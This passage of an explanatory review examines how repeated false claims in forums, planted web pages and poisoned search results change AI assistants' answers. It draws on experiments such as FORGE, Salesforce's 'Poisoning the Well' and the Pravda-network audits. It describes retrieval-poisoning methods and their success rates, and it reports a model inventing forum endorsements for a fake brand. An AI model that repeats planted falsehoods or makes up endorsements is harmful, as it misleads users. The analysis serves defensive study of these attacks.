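The researchers attributed the same fabricated articles to major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets that appeared most often in the archive. The average shifts were 0.215, 0.212 and 0.214, respectively. These similar shifts seem to contradict the finding that models favour institutions over individuals.

One likely reason is that the two experiments presented the source very differently. Schuster and colleagues put its name directly above the disputed claim, and only the name and the claim differed between the tables. The forecasting systems first turned each article into a list of bullet points, following instructions that asked for facts and figures but not the publisher. The name may have been lost, or had little effect, by the time the model made its forecast. All the fabricated articles also supported the same outcome, so the experiment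 did not set a good source directly against a bad one. If this explanation is right, an assistant that can discount a forum post could still fail to do so because its software discards the information it needs. The three defences that Lu and Zhang tried, one of which filtered articles by publisher, also had weaknesses.

Adding articles in this study also differs from repeating a table, because each fabricated article contained new invented quotations and numbers. Five articles therefore seemed to offer more evidence as well as more text. The forecasts may have moved because of the repetition, the apparent agreement between outlets, or the additional details. Testing these separately would require several copies of one article, and several articles that openly rely on the same original report.

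### The illusory truth effect in people and in models

People also tend to believe what they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a study of whether the effect extends to opinions, describes the original 1977 experiment. Students rated how valid a set of statements seemed, then rated a mixture of old and new statements two and four weeks later. They rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

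The best estimate of the effect's size comes from Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, found g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.44. Hedges' g is the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a value of 0.37 puts the average repeated statement above about 64% of new ones. Results varied widely between studies, and many didn't report all the statistics needed, but the estimate stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 under different assumptions about the missing numbers.

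Ye and colleagues review earlier experiments in which knowing the relevant facts did not reliably protect people from the effect of repetition. That effect was less dependable for extremely implausible claims. Labelling a source as unreliable may help only if people remember the label when they judge the claim.

*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to run such an experiment on people and a language model side by side. It used 100 statements, such as that the Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches, with 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by OpenAI's GPT-3. Each participant rated some statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment, and then rated a second set that included some of the same ones. Repetition raised a statement's truth rating by 0.26 points for people and 0.54 for GPT-3, on a scale from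 1 to 6, but did not raise ratings for interest, importance or sentiment in either group. The confidence intervals overlap, so the larger figure for GPT-3 doesn't establish that the model was more susceptible. OpenAI has since withdrawn that version of GPT-3, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, reused the statements on four newer models and got four different results. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts each, with one statement appearing in every feed. In the same conversation, the model then rated that statement and three it hadn't seen on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated the repeated statements.

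| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

The other ratings matter because familiarity can make people like something more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect, without making it seem truer. Qwen's ratings rose on every scale, most of all for importance, so Bouleimen and colleagues attribute its result to mere exposure. They regard Gemma as showing a genuine illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose most. That reading is generous, since its importance and sentiment ratings rose well over half as much as its truth ratings, whereas neither rose in people in Griffin's experiment. Llama's truth ratings barely rose. Truth ratings from GPT-5-nano, the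 only commercial model of the four, did not change significantly, and it rated repeated statements as less interesting.

Differences between the feeds of surrounding posts accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings, as much as differences between the statements themselves. Repetition, the type of rating and the choice of model together accounted for only 6.4%. A single prompt could therefore give a very misleading estimate of how a model responds to repetition.

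Schuster's experiment also included Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and all three switched to the repeated claim. Llama had rated a statement it had seen five times barely truer than a new one, but when two claims conflicted, it favoured the one that appeared twice over the one from a government agency. Rating one claim and choosing between two evidently test different things, so a model can appear resistant to repetition on the first test and fail the second. Choosing between claims is usually the more relevant test for corpus pollution, because an assistant asked for a date has to give one of the dates it has found.

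#### Where the comparison breaks down

Repeating a claim can lead both people and some of these models to rate it as more true, even though repetition adds no evidence. In people, GPT-3 and the three open models, the increase was smaller for statements they already rated as true.

The causes probably differ between people and models, though. The leading explanation in people is that a familiar statement is easier to process and they mistake that ease for a sign of truth. This depends on memory of repetitions that can be weeks apart. In the experiments on models, every repetition was in the prompt, and none would carry over to a new conversation. People may also believe a rumour because they have forgotten that it came from an unreliable source, but the models in Schuster's test favoured the repeated claim even though the prompt named its source. A simpler explanation for the models is that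 they learned to predict text, and in most text a detail that has appeared twice is a good guess for what comes next.

Another apparent similarity between people and GPT-3 may come from the design of the experiment. When people rate a statement for truth the first time they see it, repetition doesn't raise their later truth rating, and Griffin and colleagues found the same in GPT-3. But GPT-3 has no memory between prompts, so the researchers had to include its earlier ratings in the second prompt, and it could have copied them.

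Repeated exposure during training is closer to human memory, since it leaves a lasting change after the text is gone. Griffin and colleagues considered training GPT-3 further on the statements, but decided that this would be more like learning facts at school. The human figure of 0.37 can't be used as a forecast for models, because it is measured in units of the spread in people's ratings and doesn't convert into percentage points of probability or a number of forum posts.

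### Repeating a claim to the assistant

Users can also repeat a false claim to an assistant directly, in one long conversation. A study in *Scientific Reports* tested this on seven models, and the University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) summarises the results. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm false statements that the user kept repeating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven did worse on obscure topics. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so the answer a user got could depend on when they stopped asking. Four of the models corrected every error when the researchers gave them a second chance.

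This differs from corpus pollution because the false claim comes from the user, not from pages the assistant has found. Assistants tend to agree with their users, and a user who insists on 1874 puts pressure on the model that a forum thread does not. The two can combine if someone reads the false date on a forum and then argues for it with an assistant, especially on a subject as obscure as Carrow Point.

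The senior author, Marvin Slepian, says the models' weaknesses remain unfixed after three years of research. The study can't establish that for current assistants, because the newest model it tested, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. Other research on persistence in conversation has produced conflicting results. Bouleimen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fastowski and Kasneci in which GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the Arizona tests, resisted repeated false information well. They also cite a 2025 study in which GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs over ten rounds of discussion. Discussion can include new arguments as well as repetition, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

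## Testing assistants that search the live web

In the retrieval experiments so far, researchers either wrote the prompt or controlled the archive the model searched, but public assistants search the live web, which no researcher controls. The most direct test of corpus pollution would be to post false answers to benchmark questions repeatedly in real forums, then measure how mainstream assistants' answers and confidence changed. No one appears to have published such an experiment, though a small one would be easy to miss.

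Researchers would need the measurement steps described earlier, and to make the result convincing they would also have to:

1. Assign the questions at random to three groups, which get false posts, the same number of true posts, or no posts.
2. Use enough questions. With about 140 in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong answers from 5% to 15%.
3. Record which pages each assistant fetched, because a post that no search returns can't affect an answer through retrieval.
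4. Question the assistants on the same days for every group, since companies change their models and search indexes without notice.
5. Test each assistant with search switched on and with it off.

The number of questions in step 2 could be far too small. If searches returned the false posts for only a fifth of the questions, the rate of wrong answers to those questions would have to rise by 50 percentage points to raise the group's average by 10.

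Ethics is probably the main reason nobody has done this. Forum members would read the false posts too, and a crawler could save them before the researchers took them down. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech decided against posting anything on the live web for this reason. False posts about an invented subject such as Carrow Point would do less harm, but they couldn't show whether false posts can overturn an established fact.

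### Demonstrations on the live web

The closest experiment of this kind comes from marketing. Makosiewicz (2025), in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, describes two months of tests on Xarumei, a luxury paperweight company he made up. He works for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. He published three false stories about Xarumei, and almost every AI tool he tried used some of the false information.

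The most useful comparison is of the same tools before and after false stories about Xarumei, a fake brand, appeared online. According to PPC Land's *what ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about ai search*, Gemini and Google's AI Mode at first did not treat Xarumei as real, although search engines had indexed its website for weeks. Once the stories were online, both tools repeated details from them, such as the founder's name and a nine-employee workshop in Portland.

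Search Engine Journal objects that Xarumei had none of the outside signs of a real brand, and that the false pages supplied the specific names and numbers the questions asked for. It also defends answers that Ahrefs had counted as failures, in which the AI search engine Perplexity took "Xarumei" for a misspelling of the electronics company Xiaomi. The objection is a good one. The test also couldn't show whether false pages can displace a true answer, because Makosiewicz had made up the company's official information too.

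Chatbots repeated the BBC journalist's hot-dog article, but that test has the same limitation, because no reliable ranking of journalists' hot-dog eating existed to contradict it. He also used a single page, so the test didn't measure the effect of repetition. A Chinese case involved more than one false page. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) cites a March 2026 report by the state broadcaster CCTV on companies that seeded fake reviews online. Within hours, an invented brand could be among the top recommendations of mainstream Chinese assistants.

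In the DuckDuckGo case, an assistant contradicted a well-documented fact. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, it said that both Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, citing a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report.

The rabies story is also the closest of these cases to a flood of forum posts, but it can't show how much the many Reddit posts contributed to Search Assist's answer. Search Assist might have given the same answer from the one page that presented the story as news. Nobody tested a comparison story with one such page and no posts, or measured how often the answer came up.

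### Four stages at which a search can fail

Before a forum post can change a search assistant's answer, it has to get through four stages:

- **Finding.** The search engine has to index the post, and the assistant has to send a query that matches it.
- **Ranking.** The post has to appear among the few results that the assistant uses.
- **Reading.** The assistant's software often passes on only a short extract or the first part of a page, and the false claim has to be in that part.
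- **Answering.** The model has to use the claim despite whatever the other pages contain.

The overall probability is the product of the probabilities at each stage. If the thread about Carrow Point got through these stages with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, the assistant would give 1874 because of the thread in 8% of conversations. A tester who measured only the last stage would report 50%.

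Most researchers test the later stages in a sandbox. Their software intercepts the pages that a search returns and alters its own copies before the model reads them. The public never sees the false text, and the researchers can run the same search with and without it. However, this method skips most of the first two stages, so the researchers have to assume that the post stayed online, that the search engine indexed it and that it ranked as well as the page they altered.

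### From search results to a finished report

The Cornell Tech researchers used a sandbox of this kind to test three open research assistants, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. User-written pages made up 17–23% of the pages these systems fetched, and for each system more than half of those came from Reddit. The user-written share is probably higher than it would be for questions in general, because the researchers chose topics on which people tend to want advice from other users, such as restaurants and dating apps.

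Commercial systems can differ far more than these three. About 12% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports led to user-written pages, compared with only 3 of 748 in reports from OpenAI's equivalent. These counts are a minimum, because a system can read pages it doesn't cite. Still, a large number of forum posts might reach one company's users but very few of another's.

For each system and topic, the researchers then picked the user-written page that came up most often. Whenever a search returned it, their software added a sentence recommending an invented product, restaurant or service. If no search returned the page, the added sentence never reached the model. In other runs they altered three pages instead of one.

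| System | Pages altered | Runs in which a search returned an altered page (%) | Of those runs, reports naming the invented product (%) | Of all runs, reports naming it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 30.7 |
| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 40.9 |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2 | 48.6 | 37.1 |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5 | 52.4 | 45.8 |
| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4 | 37.8 | 21.7 |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7 | 41.7 | 32.8 |

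According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of generated reports cited the planted text. The table shows that this range is the share that named the product when a search had returned the altered page. Across all runs with one altered page, 22–37% named the product. With three altered pages, the share rose to 42–62% when a search had returned an altered page and 33–46% across all runs.

Extra pages can help a false claim in two ways. They make a search more likely to return at least one page containing the claim, and they may make the model more likely to use the claim when it appears. Most of the increase came from the searches in STORM and OmniThink, but from the model in Co-STORM. If Co-STORM had kept using the claim in 50.6% of the runs where it appeared, the overall rate would have risen from 30.7% to only 33.4%, but it rose to 40.9%. Repetition may have made the model more likely to use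 the claim, since some reports drew on more than one altered page. But the extra pages also came up for additional questions, whose answers may have been easier to influence.

Altering more pages did not always have more effect. When the researchers altered every page from one subreddit or similar section of a site, OmniThink's searches returned altered text in 86.4% of runs, the highest rate for that system. But its reports named the product in only 23.1% of those runs, compared with 37.8% when the researchers altered a single page.

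In the runs above, the systems received short search extracts, so the added sentence was a large part of what they read from that page. The researchers also tried whole Reddit threads with a longer false passage at the end. Although the passage made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of all the text a system fetched, reports still named the product in 30–53% of the runs in which a search returned the passage.

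After moderators of a supplements forum reported covert marketing, the team asked 460 more questions about supplements and similar substances, most of which had little good evidence behind them. Searches returned the altered text for 99 questions, and 46 of those 99 reports named a compound that doesn't exist. That is 46% of the affected reports and 10% of all reports. The 10% figure is the better guide to what users with varied questions would see.

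GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might have rejected more of the planted recommendations. An invented product is also easier to add to an answer than a false date. One report on Mexican food in Austin listed a fictitious restaurant alongside real ones without having to contradict anything, whereas an assistant that gives the false date 1874 has to reject the correct date, 1847.

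### One polluted page or several

Luo and Chen tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a benchmark called FORGE. For each of 225 kinds of product or service, they ran a live search, mostly in Chinese, and saved the first ten usable pages. In the saved copies of the top three pages, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one. They then gave all ten pages to 12 models and asked for five recommendations. Because the models worked from saved pages, the experiment tests how they read and answer but not how they search.

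All 12 models recommended invented brands. Gemini 3 Flash did so for 13.3% of the products, GPT-5.4 for 20.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 for 47.6% and Ministral 3, a small open model, for 73.8%. When Luo and Chen left the pages unaltered, none of the 275 answers named an invented brand. The average rate was 22.8% for phones and computers and 81.7% for places to eat, where the models knew the real alternatives less reliably. In a smaller English test, the three categories ranked in the same order.

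The researchers compared one polluted page with several, using six open models and 45 digital products. They altered pages from the top of the list down.

| Altered pages out of ten | Average rate of recommending the invented brand (%) | Range across the six models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 2–27 |
| 2 | 25 | 7–49 |
| 3 | 36 | 16–64 |
| 5 | 50 | 27–78 |
| 7 | 62 | 36–91 |
| 10 | 78 | 44–100 |

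The paper's title is therefore only partly accurate. One page was often enough for two of the six models, but only when it was the first result. In any lower position, the same page succeeded 1–4% of the time on average. A forum page could still rank first, since in more than half of the 225 searches the top page was on a site where anyone with an account can write.

In all six models, altering three pages together also produced a higher recommendation rate for the invented brand than the sum of the rates from altering each page alone. Qwen3.5-9B recommended the brand for 2% of products when only the first page was altered, for none when only the second or only the third was, and for 22% when all three were. With 45 products, one answer changes a rate by about 2 percentage points, so the individual figures are rough, but the consistency across models is hard to attribute to chance.

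This result is probably the clearest sign in any search experiment that repetition across pages matters. But it doesn't isolate the effect of adding many false posts, because each altered page also lost its main real brand. By the time all ten pages were altered, the real competitors had lost much of their support. Forum posts add false text to the web without deleting the accurate pages.

In another test, closer to a forum comment, Luo and Chen inserted a promotional paragraph into the top three pages and left the real brands in place. On a subset of 75 products, the models recommended the invented brand at an average rate of 25%, compared with 38% when the real brands were replaced. The models differed so much that one assistant's result is a poor guide to another's. GPT-5.4 never recommended the invented brand in this test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 68% of the products, about twice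 its rate when the real brands were replaced.

These tests give little support to the earlier suggestion that a model might spot suspicious repetition if it had time to reason. Luo and Chen ran two open models on all 225 products with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the rate at which the models recommended invented brands by 18 points in Qwen3.5-9B and by 9 points in GLM-4.6V-Flash. When models noticed an invented brand and rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they recommended it. Longer reasoning may help, or the difficult cases may simply have produced more text.

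Pages on several sites also look like independent sources. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested whether this apparent independence has an effect of its own. A small model, Qwen3-4B, received three reports that all rested on one unsupported claim, either from several publishers or from one. It labelled the claim verified in 78.3% of cases with several publishers and 75.0% with one, which is no clear difference. The reports came from other AI services, not from a web search, and the model made so many mistakes with one publisher that a small effect would be hard to detect. Still, the result fits Schuster and colleagues' finding that repeated text influences models more than the number of people behind it.

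### Questions with known answers

A recommendation has no single right answer, so these tests can't show whether false pages make an assistant less accurate. *Poisoning the Well*, an article by researchers at the software company Salesforce, tested search agents built on OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. It used 641 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure questions that take several searches to answer. For each question, the researchers took a wrong answer from another model and generated a document supporting it.

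The researchers first put this document directly into the agent's search results. About 80% of the final answers then matched the answer in the document, and accuracy fell from over 20% to nearly zero. Whether the document appeared in the first search or the fifth made little difference.

In the second test, the agent had to find the false document itself among more than 100,000 clean ones. The larger model gave the injected answer to 22.9% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. If the false document misled the agent about 80% of the time when it turned up, the agent must have found it for only about 29% of the questions (0.229 / 0.8). Search and ranking thus stopped most of the false documents, even though the researchers had written each one to fit its question closely. When they used three false documents per question, each more general, the model gave the injected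 answer 18.5% of the time.

These figures can include questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, so they don't measure how often false pages overturn correct answers. The larger model got only 21.9% of the questions right to begin with, so at most about 22 of the 80 points in the first test can be correct answers that became wrong. In the second test, correct answers fell by 12.9 points while injected answers reached 22.9%, so about 10 points probably replaced answers that were already wrong. Salesforce doesn't report how often the agent gave the injected answers without the false documents, so some of them may have been the agent's own mistakes.

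In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated 15,476 articles for 77 invented websites and wrote 587 questions about the people, companies and events in them. Agents could search these websites and read as many articles as they liked. In half of the runs, the first search also returned one false article as the top result. GPT-5 answered 65.1% of the questions correctly without the false article and 18.2% with it.

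That is a much larger loss than Salesforce found, even though the true claims appeared in several articles and the false one typically in only one. Position seems to have mattered more than repetition. The agents had up to 100 rounds in which to check the claim against other articles, but they seldom searched more when the sources disagreed. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current assistants may do better.

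GPT-5 also had no memory of these events to check the false article against, because the researchers had removed the questions it could answer without searching. Salesforce's questions were too obscure for memory to help much either. Both experiments show how a false page can influence an answer more than true pages the assistant could have found, but they don't measure how many false pages it would take to change the model's answer about something it already knows well, such as the year the First World War ended.

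### Changes in confidence

Counting false answers doesn't distinguish an assistant that states the false date, 1874, as settled from one that repeats it with a warning that its sources disagree.

Salesforce's researchers asked their agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100%. Confidence rose when the agents met a false document, whether the researchers supplied it or the agents had to find it. The researchers don't say by how much. When they supplied the document, accuracy was close to zero, so almost any confidence was too high. The agents also made fewer searches. They switched from looking for an answer to trying to confirm the one in the document, and often reported it even after failing to find support.

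This is the most direct evidence that a false page can raise a search assistant's stated confidence, but it doesn't establish that falsehood or repetition was the cause. Without the document, the agents failed most of the questions and may well have reported low confidence in their answers. Any page that seemed to answer the question, including a true one, might have raised it. A matched control with the right answer in the document would have settled this. The agents in Shah and Ozgur's experiment also stated their confidence, which remained high when they were wrong. This shows that they were poorly calibrated, but not that their confidence rose.

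FORGE has no confidence scores, but the wording of the answers gives some indication of confidence. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended an invented brand of screen protector and added that technology communities like V2EX, a Chinese forum, often recommended it, though the altered pages contained no such claim. Across the models, phrases about popularity and reputation were between 1.5 and 11 times as common in answers that recommended an invented brand as in answers that didn't, and cautious phrases were rarer. A user who read such an answer would think that many people had vouched for the product, when the model had made up the endorsements.

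## Judging when repetition will outweigh accurate evidence

Repetition can overturn some facts much more easily than others. Working out how much a repeated claim should count is a useful first step in judging which ones.

Suppose that everything a careful researcher knows puts the odds at 99 to 1 that the Carrow Point light first shone in 1847 and not in 1874. Each independent piece of evidence for 1874 multiplies the odds of that year by a factor $r$. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if 1874 is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if 1847 is right. After $n$ pieces of evidence with the same factor,

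$$\text{odds of 1874} = \frac{1}{99} \times r^n.$$

If each independent forum post doubles the odds that its date is right, seven people who looked up the date separately raise the odds to 128 to 99, a probability of about 56%. If six of them copied the first person's post, only that post is evidence, so the odds are 2 to 99, or about 2%. For a more obscure fact, the researcher might start with odds of only 2 to 1 against the forum's claim.

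| Starting odds for the true date | False date at the start | After seven independent posts | After one post and six copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 1% | 56% | 2% |
| 2 to 1 | 33% | 98% | 50% |

A researcher who mistakes copies for independent reports will favour the false date after seven posts in the first case and after only two in the second. Counting the copies as one report gives little protection for the obscure fact, because a single post is enough to leave the researcher favouring neither date.

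Recognising copies protects a researcher much better than being very sure at the start. Even if the initial odds against a claim were a million to one, 20 posts would be enough to outweigh them if each post doubled the odds in the claim's favour and the researcher counted them all as independent, since $2^{20}$ is just over a million.

A factor of 2 is also too high for a deliberate flood of posts. If the same people would have posted 1874 whatever the true date was, their posts should get a factor of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Accurate pages need the same scrutiny, because fifty travel sites that copied 1847 from one gazetteer count as only one report.

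This arithmetic is a standard for judging language models, which do not themselves multiply odds or keep a list of independent sources. In training, the small models described earlier changed their answers far more slowly than the careless researcher would, and one of them often still ranked the true capital first after 500 false statements. When the evidence is in the prompt, models can fall well short of the standard, as they did when Schuster and colleagues showed them the same user's table twice. A tester can check any assistant by showing it one copy of a false post and then seven copies. If the false answer is more probable with seven copies, the assistant is treating repetition as evidence.

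### Obscure facts and data voids

Obscure facts are vulnerable mainly because little accurate text competes with the false text. In Luo and Chen's shopping test, the models recommended invented brands far more often for places to eat than for phones, where they had learned more about the real alternatives. In *Layer of Truth*, by contrast, models shifted more on common facts than on specialised ones. But the researchers set the share of false statements themselves, which removed the difference usually found on the open web, where text about an obscure fact is more one-sided than text about a famous one.

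Deployed AI assistants give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the paper.

Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd wrote about data voids in 2019, when the concern was search engines. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that the people exploiting these gaps wanted anyone who searched for a new term to find plenty of material, so they surrounded it with many pages rather than trying to send readers to one website. When a search returns few results, even a poor, false page can rank first.

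Even a heavily covered subject can contain a data void, because a void depends on the particular search. *AI and Data Voids*, by McKenzie Sadeghi (2025), an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gives an example from the war in Ukraine. In January 2025, Russian state media circulated a story that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike. Denmark's defence command denied it, but several chatbots repeated the story as fact. Hardly anything else online contained the name, so a question that included it would mostly have brought up the false story. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, which had extensive news coverage in many languages, every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity.

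False claims about events that never happened often create data voids, where little reliable coverage exists, because reliable outlets seldom report that nothing happened. GDI, a group that monitors online disinformation, tested two models for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It used claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets barely covered, including one that Russia had captured the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claims in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128.

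Those figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia or warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. These rates are still high, but GDI chose the questions because they were voids, so the rates are a poor guide to how the models answer ordinary questions. The answers were also inconsistent. Over eight attempts at the Volnoye question, Mistral's replies ranged from finding no evidence for the capture to stating it as settled fact, so a single test could have produced either result.

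### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers disagree about how the Pravda network, a real case of mass repetition, has affected chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They attributed this to the network's flooding of search results and web crawlers. A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that only 5% of answers from four chatbots supported such claims. They attributed those answers to gaps in reliable information.

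NewsGuard's audit covered 15 false claims. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, the analysts put each claim to each chatbot in three styles, which they called innocent, leading and malign, and collected 450 answers. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5% of the answers repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive.

Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on one day in April 2025. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely followed very specific Pravda stories. They asked each chatbot every question in English four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers supported the false claim. Gemini's rate was 13.5% in both cities, which implies that it gave 14 of the 21.

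Including the three widely debunked claims doesn't explain why this rate was so much lower. Even if all 21 bad answers came from the other ten questions, the rate for those ten would be only 6.6% (21 of 320).

The malign prompts probably explain more of the difference. They made up a third of NewsGuard's sample and were designed to get the chatbot to produce the false claim. If all of them had succeeded, they could have accounted for nearly the whole 33%, even if no chatbot had failed on an innocent question. That case is extreme, but it shows why a pooled rate is hard to interpret. The studies also used different chatbots and counted answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of confusing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's published split has a separate category for debunks, but outsiders can't check how it classified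 borderline answers without its full prompts and coding rules.

The two studies agree much more closely on how often chatbots linked to the Pravda network. NewsGuard found links to false Pravda stories in 56 of 450 answers (12%), and Alyukov's team found Pravda links in 34 of 416 (8%). The studies therefore disagree mostly about what the chatbots did with the claims, not how often Pravda's pages reached them.

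#### Voids or flooding?

The argument that data voids explain the Pravda links depends on which questions produced them. If flooding had broadly corrupted the chatbots, the links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers with Pravda links |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Questions adapted from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
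| Very specific Pravda claims | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

This pattern is good evidence that obscurity matters, although it comes from only 13 questions and nearly all the links were in Copilot's answers. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a campaign targeting data voids would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it, and that a campaign targeting voids would concentrate on niche stories. That is a reasonable argument about the network's intentions, but indiscriminate mass translation can also fill voids by accident.

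Ridl, a site that publishes analysis of Russian politics, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible, which seems right. False pages give an assistant a claim to repeat, and a void means that few accurate pages compete with them. The dispute is partly about whom to blame, but anyone trying to protect an assistant from false claims has to deal with the same answer either way.

Neither study measured the effect of repetition. That would require comparing similar claims that appeared on different numbers of pages, or checking whether one Pravda page would have had as much effect as hundreds. Sadeghi argues that saturation is the real problem. In May 2025, NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the same stories from other unreliable sites. This shows that removing one network doesn't necessarily remove its claims. But she also calls repetition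 by AI "almost inevitable" once a falsehood has spread through dozens of fronts, and her own Bucha example counts against that.

The studies also can't show whether the answers came from training data or live search. Common Crawl held very few pages from the English-language Pravda site until late 2024, so live search more likely explains most of the answers in early 2025, though developers have other sources of training text.

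Researchers also disagree about how many people see such answers. Alyukov and colleagues think few users will, because someone has to ask a specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards then have to fail. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the European Union. Its method is very rough. For example, it converts the share of people who use chatbots for news directly into monthly visits, and infers their interest in Ukraine from Google searches. Still, people have so many conversations with chatbots that even a small share of them can produce many wrong answers.

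### A false story about Armenia

A smaller test shows how much a single topic and the style of the prompts can affect an audit's result. In March 2026, fake videos showed the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Journalists at the Armenian outlet CivilNet, which exposed the fakes, later asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude whether internationally renowned artists had criticised him. They asked each model twice in each of three languages: Armenian, Russian and English. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) reports that 11 of the 24 answers were a confident yes.

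The test doesn't establish that the fake videos caused those answers. The journalists had no measurements from before the videos appeared, and a model might guess that some famous artist has criticised almost any prime minister. Three of the people the chatbots named, including the singer Serj Tankian, were not the musicians in the videos. CivilNet found no such criticism by them, so the chatbots may have made up the details.

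The story was one of seven false narratives in a larger test of 504 answers. The journalists asked about each narrative with a neutral question, then a leading question built on a false premise, then an instruction to argue for the narrative while playing a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst. The share of answers containing direct propaganda was 7.2% for neutral questions, 4.2% for leading ones and 53.3% for role-play. Pooling the three would give about 22%, roughly three times the rate for neutral questions.

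Even the 7.2% is mostly about one story. Of the 12 wrong answers to neutral questions, 11 concerned the artists. The other six narratives together produced one wrong answer in about 144. An average rate for "disinformation about Armenia" would hide the one question on which these chatbots failed almost half the time. (The journalists suggest that leading questions did better because a false premise is easier to spot. That may be true, but the difference is only about five answers.)

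The audits so far differ so much in their questions and scoring that their headline rates can't be compared directly.

| Audit | Questions | Chatbots or models | Answers | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 Pravda claims in three styles | 10 | 450 | Repeated the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions on Pravda claims | 4 | 416 | Supported the claim | 5% |
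| NPR | 15 state-backed claims, neutral and leading | 6 | 180 | Failed to debunk it clearly | About 25% |
| Hovhannisyan and colleagues | 7 narratives about Armenia in three styles | 4 | 504 | Direct propaganda | 4–53%, by style |
| GDI | Claims with little mainstream coverage | 2 | 256 | Repeated it, with or without a warning | 70–71% |

### Language

Chatbots seem to do worse in languages where reliable reporting is weak. In January 2025, NewsGuard tested ten false claims in seven languages, and chatbots confirmed them in just over a quarter of 2,100 answers, according to the German broadcaster DW. Sadeghi reports that the results were worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, and points to weaker fact-checking, limited press freedom and large amounts of state-affiliated news. A general shortage of text can't be the reason, because all three languages are among the world's most widely used.

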